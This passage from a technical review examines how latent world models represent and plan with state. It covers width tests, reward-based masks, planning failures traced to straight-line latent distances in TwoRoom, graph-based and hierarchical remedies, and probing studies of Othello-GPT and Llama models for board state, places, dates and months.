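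Without the action loss, success also varied widely with chance associations in the data, from 6% to 61% depending on which recordings received which look. With the loss, it ranged only from 74% to 78%. Even with the loss, the encoder did not learn to ignore appearance in general. On looks absent from training, success was only 13%, compared with 4% without the loss.

Earlier, Ivashkov and colleagues found that replacing the Gaussian requirement with an action loss made the block's orientation harder to recover. Shi and colleagues use both, which seems sensible because the Gaussian requirement encourages the encoder to keep variation that reveals little about the latest action.

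### Rewards and values

Reward is the most selective training signal. Feng and colleagues use it to decide which parts of Dreamer 3's latent state an agent needs. They multiply each coordinate by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Training favours masks that preserve information about the reward and the task, and it penalises the total size of the mask. The agent's policy receives only the masked state. Each new task adds 32 coordinates, a number the designers also chose in advance.

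Feng and colleagues' definition of a sufficient state includes the variables that directly affect the reward and the variables that affect those one step earlier. This may be too narrow for planning, since bisimulation in the corridor had to trace the reward back through every earlier step. A variable that influences the reward only after three steps could fall outside the definition, even though the policy might need it.

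In a simulated world where a robot stacks cubes, small probes were trained on the model's latent states to find out what information the states retained. The table shows the share of variance the probes explained, with DINO-WM trained on the same data for comparison.

| Quantity | Feng and colleagues' model | DINO-WM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.09 |
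| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Object size | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Gripper position | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Gripper opening | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The reward-based model dropped information about size, which DINO-WM's pretrained features retained. The low score for the gripper's opening is harder to reconcile with sufficiency, since a robot has to open and close its gripper to stack cubes.

The training data mattered as much as the loss, because a latent state can lack a variable if the agent never took an action that revealed it. A cube's mass can't be observed until the robot moves the cube, so Feng and colleagues train the agent to try actions that reveal such differences. When the agent collected the same amount of data at random, the probes explained only 3% of the variance in mass and 16% in orientation.

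On a box-closing task, their agent succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 75% for DINO-WM and 26% for the original Dreamer 3. But TD-MPC2 did better on a hard reaching task. On new tasks, removing the mask reduced performance more than removing either of the other two parts of the training objective. This suggests that dropping irrelevant coordinates helps an agent transfer what it has learned.

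MuZero relies even more on rewards and values, since it has no reconstruction loss. This makes it unsuitable for recordings without rewards. Fu and colleagues had to train their version of MuZero to imitate the recorded actions instead, so its poor results in their comparison are weak evidence about training on values.

A value-trained model can also be unreliable for behaviour it has not experienced. Value equivalence guarantees correct values only for a chosen set of policies, and MuZero learns from the moves it plays. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues found that MuZero's model evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly, which limited how much planning with it could improve the agent's behaviour. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours moves to which the learned policy gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.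 An agent can therefore score well with a latent state and model that would be inadequate for a planner that considers very different actions.

### What a width test can establish

If a model succeeds at some width, the task needs no more coordinates than that, given the same predictor, planner and standard of success. A failure at a smaller width shows only that one training recipe failed, because training with another loss, a different safeguard against collapse or a second stage of compression might succeed at the same width.

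LeWorldModel's test shows that block pushing needs at most about 184 coordinates per image. The lower limit comes from theory, since a continuous code needs at least five coordinates to distinguish all still scenes. The experiment does not show where between 5 and 184 the requirement lies.

Researchers could narrow this range by training a wide model, compressing its latent states and planning with the compressed version. They could also repeat the width test with several training signals while keeping the internal size of the encoder and predictor fixed. The lowest width at which any version succeeds would be the best estimate of the upper limit. The test should include varied appearances and unfamiliar actions if the model will have to handle them, because a width that works under narrow conditions may be too small for broader ones.

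## Planning experiments: when the information is present but cannot be used

A latent state can contain everything a planner needs in a form the planner can't use. LeWorldModel, the 192-coordinate model of Maes and colleagues, plans with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. With the settings in its released code, planning goes as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image as latent states.
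2. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell curve. Each sequence covers five steps of the dynamics model, and each of those steps stands for five small actions, which makes 25 actions in total.
3. Roll out each sequence to get a predicted final latent state ẑ.
4. Score each sequence with the terminal cost, ‖ẑ − z_goal‖².
5. Fit a new bell curve to the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, draw 300 more from it, and repeat until there have been 30 rounds.
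6. Carry out the average of the last 30 sequences, take a new image and start again.

For each plan, the planner therefore compares 9,000 action sequences and runs the dynamics model 45,000 times. It ranks the sequences only by their terminal cost. If the goal is more than 25 actions away, no sequence can reach it, so the planner has to use this cost to rank places along the way.

### The TwoRoom puzzle

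In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a door, so the state is just the dot's position. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, recounts that LeWorldModel reached only about 87% of its goals there, compared with 97% to 100% for rival models. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model's Gaussian requirement covers too many dimensions for such a simple world. Sub-JEPA's gains support this explanation but don't show what goes wrong in the planner.

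Lost information is an unlikely cause. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and paper, and a linear probe on the latent states explained 99.8% of the variance in the dot's position. The number of dimensions in use depended on the training pipeline. The participation ratio was 18.6 in one version and 67.8 in another that prepared the actions and images differently, although the probe recovered the position equally well from both.

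Singh's main finding was that the test described in the LeWorldModel paper's appendix differs from the one in the released code. The appendix describes goals 100 frames ahead with a budget of 150 steps, while the code uses goals 25 frames ahead and 50 steps. Maes and colleagues' own trained network solved 84% of 50 tasks under the code's settings and 14% under the appendix's. Only the 84% is close to the published figure. The appendix's settings are also a strange test for this dataset, because no recording is longer than 101 frames. A goal 100 frames ahead therefore exists only in recordings that ran out of time, and the policy that made those recordings had reached its own target in 1.5% of them.

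The choice of protocol explains how one network can score both 84% and 14%. It doesn't explain why the planner fails or, if Maes and colleagues tested rival models in the same way, why those models did better. Small gaps between models deserve some suspicion. Singh's best version solved 94% of the same 50 tasks, but even that ten-point advantage over the released network could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The sharp drop in success when the goals were farther away is a more useful clue to why the planner fails.

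### Distances that mislead

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) followed up this clue by mapping the terminal cost. The researchers placed the dot at each of 1,882 positions, encoded the images and computed each encoding's distance to the encoded goal. The cost was low around the goal, as it should be, but it was also low in some regions far away. In every failed attempt the dot got stuck. One run ended 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at a spot whose cost was among the lowest 3% on the map.

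Within 12 pixels of the goal, the cost ranked positions almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest path, but over the whole map the correlation was −0.17. Methods that use only each latent state's nearest neighbours could still arrange the latent states into a recognisable floor plan. Methods that preserve straight-line distances or project onto the two main directions of variance made the rooms overlap.

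These results suggest that the latent states lie on a curved surface, while the planner measures distance in a straight line through the surrounding space. This can trap the planner. Suppose an encoder maps a corridor onto 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1, with the goal at 0 degrees and the agent at 300. The straight-line distance between them is 2 sin(150°) = 1, but it rises to 2 at 180 degrees, on the way back to the goal. If the agent can plan only 60 degrees ahead, every move toward the goal increases the distance that the planner is trying to minimize. The agent therefore stays where it is, even though a probe could read its position perfectly.

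Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the code is an exact rotation of the world's variables. Even then, straight-line distance in TwoRoom would ignore the wall. But the wall doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Singh compared goals in the same room with equally distant goals in the other room. One network reached 79% of the same-room goals and 40% of the other-room goals, while a network with better predictions reached 15% and 21%. Some of the misleading low-cost regions that You, Tao and colleagues found were in the room where the dot started.

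Their remedy is to measure distance along the surface. They encode 5,000 training images and connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each connection has the straight-line distance as its length, and Dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest route through the network from image i to image j. For a predicted state q and a goal g, the new cost is

C(q, g) = min [‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖],

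where vᵢ is one of the four encoded images nearest to q and vⱼ is one of the four nearest to g. If q and g are very close together, the cost is simply the straight-line distance. The encoder and dynamics model stay exactly as they were, and planning takes at most 7% longer.

On 300 TwoRoom tasks per distance, replacing the straight-line cost with the graph cost raised success from 91% to nearly 100% for goals 25 steps away, from 66% to 100% at 50 steps, and from 27% to 95% at 75 steps. The straight-line cost still did worse when the planner compared four times as many action sequences. The graph cost also penalises predictions that are far from all the training images, which might have explained the gain. You, Tao and colleagues therefore tested adding that penalty to straight-line distances between the encoded images, and success at 75 steps was only 41%.

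The most informative control replaced the dynamics model with a perfect predictor. The simulator ran each candidate sequence, and the encoder processed the actual result. The table shows the percentage of the farthest goals that were reached, on 100 tasks each.

| Task | Straight line, learned predictor | Straight line, perfect predictor | Along the surface, learned predictor | Along the surface, perfect predictor |
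| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Block pushing | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

In TwoRoom, perfect prediction didn't help the straight-line planner. For nearer goals it lowered success from 92% to 84%, possibly because the learned model's errors had sometimes made progress look easier than it was. On the cube task, both the planner's objective and the predictions mattered. Block pushing remained difficult even with both improved. You, Tao and colleagues suspect contact is the problem, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it but can do very different things. The distances they use are also the same in both directions, whereas some actions are hard to undo.

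The graph can be wrong. On one set of tasks, success at the farthest TwoRoom goals fell from 96% to 57% when the graph was built from 625 images instead of 5,000, and to 45% when it was built with 60 neighbours instead of 15. Both graphs contained connections through the wall, which probably sent the planner toward false shortcuts. Like nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension, the method needs enough samples to follow the surface closely. You, Tao and colleagues tested it only on goals from the training recordings.

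### Straightening the latent space

Another approach is to train the encoder so that straight lines in latent space become more useful for planning. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026) added a penalty to LeWorldModel's training for changes in the latent state's direction of movement from one step to the next. The strongest penalty raised success on TwoRoom from 90% to 99% and on the cube task from 77% to 87%, but lowered it on block pushing from 95% to 21%.

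The penalty also brings the predicted outcomes of different actions closer together. This can help if the remaining differences mostly reflect distance to the goal. If the penalty is too strong, these differences shrink too, and the planner can hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in block pushing, where only weak penalties were harmless. A latent space that is easier to plan in for one task can therefore be worse for another.

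Having 192 coordinates doesn't by itself prevent good planning, since Sub-JEPA, the graph cost and the straightening penalty all improved results without changing that number. But Maes and colleagues may still be right about the Gaussian requirement's role in the TwoRoom puzzle. An encoder can spread two degrees of freedom over 192 directions only by bending the surface, and bending makes straight-line distances misleading. Nobody has yet tested this link directly, for example by measuring the curvature at several strengths of the requirement.

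LeWorldModel's width test on block pushing used the straight-line cost, so its narrow latent states may have contained enough information but arranged it in a way that made straight-line distance a poor guide for planning. Repeating the test with distances along the surface would show how much of the 184-coordinate threshold comes from the cost.

### How far ahead the ranking holds

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests world models that use large pretrained image and video encoders and control a simulated robot arm. The main test mixes the next five steps of an expert demonstration with 100 random alternatives. The model rolls out each sequence and scores it by how close it comes to an image from later in the demonstration. The ranking counts as reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

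With five different encoders, the ranking was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Making the dynamics model 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range. Training it on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five to ten steps for one encoder, and still longer rollouts did not extend it further. Rolling out as far as the target during planning made the ranking reliable at 20 steps, the farthest distance in that test.

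Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored outcomes by the true distances of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. With five-step rollouts, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. Success with the learned model was 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have improved planning at that distance.

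The physical distances were correct here, unlike in TwoRoom, but physical distance doesn't measure how much work remains. A robot may have to move its hand away from the target position to get into place for a grasp, and a five-step rollout can end before this detour brings the hand closer to the target. A longer rollout or a nearer target reduces the problem.

Experiments on complete tasks are consistent with this. When the robot planned from its first image without looking again, it succeeded 23% of the time. Replanning from a new image after every step raised this only to 30%. Rolling out thirty steps instead of five raised it to 47% with the same amount of computation, and to 52% with six times as much. With intermediate targets five steps ahead, the five-step planner reached 76%. Those targets came from an expert's solution to the same task, so the 76% measures how well the robot can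 do when it is given good targets.

### One-step error and success

Developers often choose between world models by their error in predicting the next latent state. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, explain why this can be a poor guide. Let D(u) be the true final distance to the goal after action sequence u, measured in latent space, and D̂(u) the distance the model predicts. If the planner picks û, the sequence with the lowest predicted distance, and u* is the best one, then

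D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 · max |D̂(u) − D(u)|,

where the maximum is over all the sequences the planner considers. For example, suppose two sequences would end at distances 3 and 5, and the model is wrong by 1 about each. It may then predict 4 for both, and the planner may pick the worse one, which costs 2.

The bound depends on the largest error among the planner's candidate sequences, but developers usually measure the average error on recorded data. The candidates can lead to states unlike any in the recordings. Because the planner chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of thousands, it also tends to select sequences whose cost the model underestimates.

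Errors also build up during a rollout, much as the rounding errors of one-hot codes do. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a bound on this growth. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total after five steps is at most 5ε when the model doesn't magnify existing errors, and at most 31ε when it can double them at every step. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore have very different rollout errors.

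You, Zhang and colleagues trained models like LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and block pushing. Across all runs, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with one-step error on held-out data and 0.62 with a measure of rollout accuracy on states the planner actually reached. These numbers are rough because each setting had only three training runs. On block pushing, three models with nearly the same one-step error had success rates from 78% to 92%, but such a narrow range of errors makes a correlation hard to detect.

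Singh's comparison covers a sevenfold range of errors, but only three models. An error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves. The last two columns give the percentage of goals reached.

| Model | One-step error | Goals 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goals 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78 | 80 |
| Released LeWorldModel | 0.410 | 84 | 14 |
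| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94 | 26 |
| Random actions | – | 18 | 2 |

Success rose as the error fell for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With a 50-step limit, the two more accurate models ended up farther from distant goals, on average, than random actions did. A more accurate model may make the planner follow a misleading cost more closely, which would fit the result with the perfect predictor. However, Singh's models overshot their goals, whereas those of You, Tao and colleagues got stuck. The early version also used one past frame while the others used three, so accuracy may not be the cause.

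Prediction still matters, since perfect prediction raised success on the cube task from 50% to 74% once the planner used a better cost function. But the theorem only addresses prediction error. With a perfect predictor, D̂ equals D, so the bound guarantees that the planner makes the best possible choice as measured by D. The straight-line planner still missed 81% of the farthest TwoRoom goals because the distance it minimised didn't measure progress towards them.

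Besides the necessary information, a world model for planning needs rollouts that stay accurate for every action sequence the planner considers. The objective the planner minimizes must also decrease as the task nears completion, at least over the length of a rollout. Predictive sufficiency guarantees neither. For example, a latent state for block pushing could determine every future image exactly, while straight-line distances between latent states remained a poor guide for planning.

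### Planning through subgoals

Hierarchical models are meant to supply the nearby targets that short rollouts need. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which has two levels. The upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state, it generates states the system could reach within 25 steps. Each noise vector produces one such state, which serves as a subgoal, so the planner can treat the noise as an action. The planner searches for a sequence of five noise vectors whose subgoals lead to a state close to the goal. The lower level, an ordinary world model, then plans the actions that reach each subgoal.

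The upper level has to be realistic, because a planner will exploit any impossible jump that brings it closer to the goal. ID-WM therefore penalises extreme noise values, which tend to produce such jumps. ID-WM doesn't need an expert's solution to the task.

On block pushing from images, ID-WM used DINO-WM as its lower level, so comparing it with DINO-WM alone shows what the hierarchy adds. HWM is also hierarchical, and its upper level plans with compressed action sequences. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

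| Distance to the goal | DINO-WM alone | HWM | ID-WM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 steps | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| 50 steps | 16 | 46 | 60 |
| 75 steps | 0 | 14 | 50 |
| Random start and goal | 0 | 2 | 26 |

The hierarchy helped most where a single level failed completely, but ID-WM still failed to reach about three quarters of the random goals. When it received the positions and angle directly instead of images, it reached 77% of them, compared with 21% for a single-level planner. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from working from images.

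ID-WM still uses straight-line distance, both to reach each subgoal and to judge whether the last subgoal is close to the final goal. The distance to each subgoal is now short, but the distance from the last subgoal to the final goal can still mislead the planner, as straight-line distance did in TwoRoom. Distances along the surface might help at the upper level, though Zhou and colleagues did not test them.

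The size of the latent state matters more here than in ordinary planning. Each noise vector has as many coordinates as the state it generates, so choosing five subgoals with a 192-coordinate latent state would mean searching over 960 numbers. An ordinary plan of 25 two-dimensional actions has only 50 numbers. Zhou and colleagues name compact representations as a way to make the search easier.

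## Probing language models for an internal state of the world

In the planning experiments, designers chose one vector as the latent state and trained a model to predict it. Developers train language models to predict the next token of a text, without designating any vector as the state. If a language model tracks the situation the text describes, that information is somewhere in its activations, and researchers use probes to look for it.

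Much of the method comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules or any indication that there was a board, and learned to predict the next square.

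After training, the model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### How a probe works

To probe Othello-GPT for the board, researchers run it on many partial games and record the 512 activations h after one of its layers. They label each recording with the true content of a square: black, white or empty. A linear probe gives each label c on square s a score,

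score(s, c) = w(s, c) · h,

which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w and leaves Othello-GPT unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on recordings they held back.

A nonlinear probe adds a layer of computation between the activations and the scores, so it can find quantities encoded in a more complicated form. But its success is weaker evidence that the model encodes a quantity than a linear probe's success, because the nonlinear probe may do part of the computation itself.

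Probes can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned, so researchers use several controls. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. On Othello, such probes labelled 71% to 75% of squares correctly, because the activations of a random network still carry some information about the moves. Another control is to shuffle the labels, as Shai and colleagues did in the experiments on belief geometry. If a probe still fits the shuffled training data well, it must be memorising, which means its capacity is too large. Researchers can limit capacity directly by using a linear probe or only a few principal components.

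Another control is to hold out whole groups of items from the probe's training data. Suppose a probe estimates the coordinates of cities. If it is trained on other French cities, it can place Lyon fairly well just by detecting that Lyon is French. It can't do this if the researchers hold out all French cities.

Even with these controls, a score means little until one knows how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the whole input:

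recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe score of 0.6 recovers 25% of the range between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, but 92% if the floor is 0 and the ceiling 0.65. Garg measured this share in small transformers that combine the results of several noisy studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the recovered share stayed at about 80% and the lower score was not evidence of a worse representation.

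Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the network's predicted moves are legal on the new board.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues' linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of squares in every layer, only slightly fewer than on the untrained network. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

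They then altered the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. With this intervention, the network's top predictions had an average of 0.12 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without it. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. It was most effective when they repeated the edit in five layers. In one example, after an edit to a single layer, the next layer restored the original disc.

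*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same network does have a linear code for the board. The code represents each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy in the best layer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0 |
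| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6 |

The linear colour probe fails because colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m · t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t can separate the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the two white ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but a nonlinear probe can compute the product. The model therefore did encode the board linearly, by whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or the opponent, but the first probes were trained to predict disc colour.

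The linear code also made interventions easier. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

Garg's floor for Othello is the accuracy of a predictor that is given which player placed each disc but never flips one. This predictor labels 80% of squares with the right colour, more than the linear colour probe does. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of colours, the floor is 81%, and the linear probe's 99% covers 92% of the range above the floor. This probe's score therefore depends on the flips, which the network had to compute.

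The network seems to predict legal moves using both its internal representation of the board and a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the moves were correct in an earlier layer than the whole board, which wouldn't happen if the network always worked out the board first. A shortcut may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in endgames.

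### Local rules and shared codes

A network can represent a board accurately while computing it piecemeal. In 2024, researchers analysing Othello-GPT found neurons that apply rules to particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right because the move often captures discs in that row, but the move may have captured discs along a diagonal instead, and other neurons then have to correct the error. On this view, Othello-GPT contains a collection of local rules and no general procedure for flipping discs.

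To measure how well this description holds, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to at most four successive questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, it explained more than 70% of the variance. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

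They also switched off only the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a certain move legal. With the centre of the board excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore behave as the trees predict, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the probability from falling that far.

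*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites the 2024 work as evidence that the network's world model is fragmented, and describes the causal role of probed board states as unproven. For Othello-GPT, the interventions provide much of the missing causal evidence. A fragmented world model is compatible with the probing results, because local rules can produce an accurate board. Fragmentation matters more for reliability, since a collection of local rules can fail in positions that none of them covers.

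Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, raise a different objection, that probes can pick up accidental correlations and that separate probes for each square don't show how the network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row.

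Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were very similar to the other model's, even when the map was learned without matched pairs of positions. They consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board than probing. It is good evidence that the models share a structure, but all the models had received the same lists of moves, so part of that structure may be an encoding of the moves.

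### The dimension of the Othello board

Linear probes for Othello use 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions are built from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, and it converts the activations into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

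score(s, c) = r(s) · B f(c).

The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 dimensions for the squares and two for the labels. One label dimension separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. The vectors for the squares lie on a curved surface, where the board's rows and columns appear in order. Interventions based on this probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

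B has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, whereas a separate pair of coordinates for every square would need 128. Lee and colleagues also show that the ordinary linear probes can be recovered from the factored one. This is expected when the squares have 64 dimensions, because the factored probe can then reproduce any set of linear probes. The evidence for shared structure is the reduction to 52 dimensions and the orderly arrangement of the squares. The drop from 128 to 104 is less than a fifth, so this is much weaker factoring than Shai and colleagues found in their transformers. The board takes at most about 99 bits, since 60 squares have three possible labels and the four central ones are never empty.

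Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip. The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards. Directions learned from one game changed the predicted moves in the other almost as well as that game's own directions did, so the network largely uses one code for both boards. The more often the two boards differed at a square, the more the codes for that square differed (R² = 0.95 in the last layer).

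A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 tracks which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit in positions where the moves so far fitted both games, and measured how the network divided its probability among moves legal in only one game. The share for ordinary Othello was 48% without steering, 68% with steering in one direction and 1% with steering in the other.

In another variant, players remove trapped discs from the board, so few lists of moves are legal in both games. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 in 20 million of the variant's games to be ambiguous after ten moves. On such lists, a probe for the ordinary board was right about 99% of the time, but a probe for the variant's board was right only 67% of the time. In the theory of prediction, a perfect predictor keeps any difference between histories that affects the future at all. This network mostly dropped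 one that would hardly ever have improved its predictions.

The code does not depend on the names of the squares either. When the second game was ordinary Othello with the 64 square names scrambled, the two sets of probe directions had a similarity of 0.03 before alignment and 0.98 after a single rotation per layer. Random directions treated the same way reached 0.68.

### Places and dates

In natural language there is no complete list of what a model should keep track of, so researchers probe for facts they can look up. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They entered the names of places, people and works, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. They also found individual neurons that track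 place or time, and concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of this test with word vectors that predate large language models. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, and a name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Wikipedia2Vec also gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so two people with the same name have different vectors. Neither method processes a name in context.

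| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

R², the share of variance explained, mostly reflects rough location here. A predictor that is given only each place's country and guesses the average position of that country's places reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, Llama 2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors. Llama 2 still locates places more precisely than the article vectors do, with a median error less than a third as large.

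Probes did even worse on whole continents held out of training. For every representation, their predicted coordinates were less accurate than a constant guess at the average. This is evidence against a single latitude axis that a probe can easily find and extend to new continents. It doesn't rule one out, because a probe with thousands of activations can instead fit the training continents using cues that identify countries.

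The number of dimensions involved is also unclear. Reducing Llama 2's 4,096 activations to 300 principal components lowered R² only from 0.88 to about 0.86, so a probe of this accuracy needs at most 300 linear directions. That upper limit is loose, because the probe predicts only two coordinates.

Garg used an even simpler baseline, which predicts location from only the short letter combinations in each name. It reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for the United States, and the published probes recovered 63% to 77% of the range above those scores. For places within New York City, where many names contain a borough or a number that indicates the location, the baseline reached 0.33. The published scores there were 0.22 for the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.36 for the largest. The largest model's lead over the baseline is within the margin of error, so these scores are not evidence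 that the models encode a map of the city.

Testing a probe on a different kind of text from its training data is more demanding. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements that one number is larger than another, a classifier using only the wording reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success there is little evidence that it detects more than wording. But probes trained on these comparisons also reached 97% on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier trained on the same comparisons did no better than chance.

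### Keeping track of changing facts

A world model must track changes as well as fixed facts such as the coordinates of places. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned two language models on artificial language tasks. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, they found that the activations encoded the state of the described world at least weakly.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines where a model keeps such a state. Its texts describe a series of operations that change the state of several boxes, followed by a query about one of them. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token did not reliably recover the state of all the boxes. The model seems to gather the state of the relevant box only after the query.

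This may mean that the model keeps only what its goal requires, or that it leaves the facts spread across many tokens. A transformer can use the activations of every earlier token, so it can store each fact where the text stated it and collect the facts later. Its latent state is then the set of vectors for all the text so far, which grows with every token, as in the video generators that store past frames. A probe at one token reads only what the model has gathered there. In Othello, any part of the board can affect which moves are legal, so gathering the whole board at every move helps the network predict legal moves.

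A model can also report a fact correctly but fail to use it. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models, which process images as well as text, on 47 small worlds. In 40 of them, the 27-billion-parameter model answered a direct question about the spatial state correctly but failed a task that required transforming that state. The two smaller models did the same in 33 and 34 worlds. How a question is posed may matter too, since *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) finds that adding worked examples to a prompt can lead models to use representations they have formed from that prompt.

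### Circles for weekdays and months

A probe for a single number finds one direction, but some quantities need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) gave language models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, the two strongest principal components in a Mistral model arranged the seven days in a circle, and those in a Llama model did the same for the twelve months. A continuous code for a circle needs at least two coordinates.

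A circular code alone does not make a model good at calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circular codes too, but Engels and colleagues found that its accuracy on both tasks was trivial.

A model that can do arithmetic on months does not necessarily use the circle to do it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B converts the month into its general code for numbers, adds there, and converts the sum back into a month in its late layers. To find the month six months after August, it in effect computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of moving halfway around the circle.

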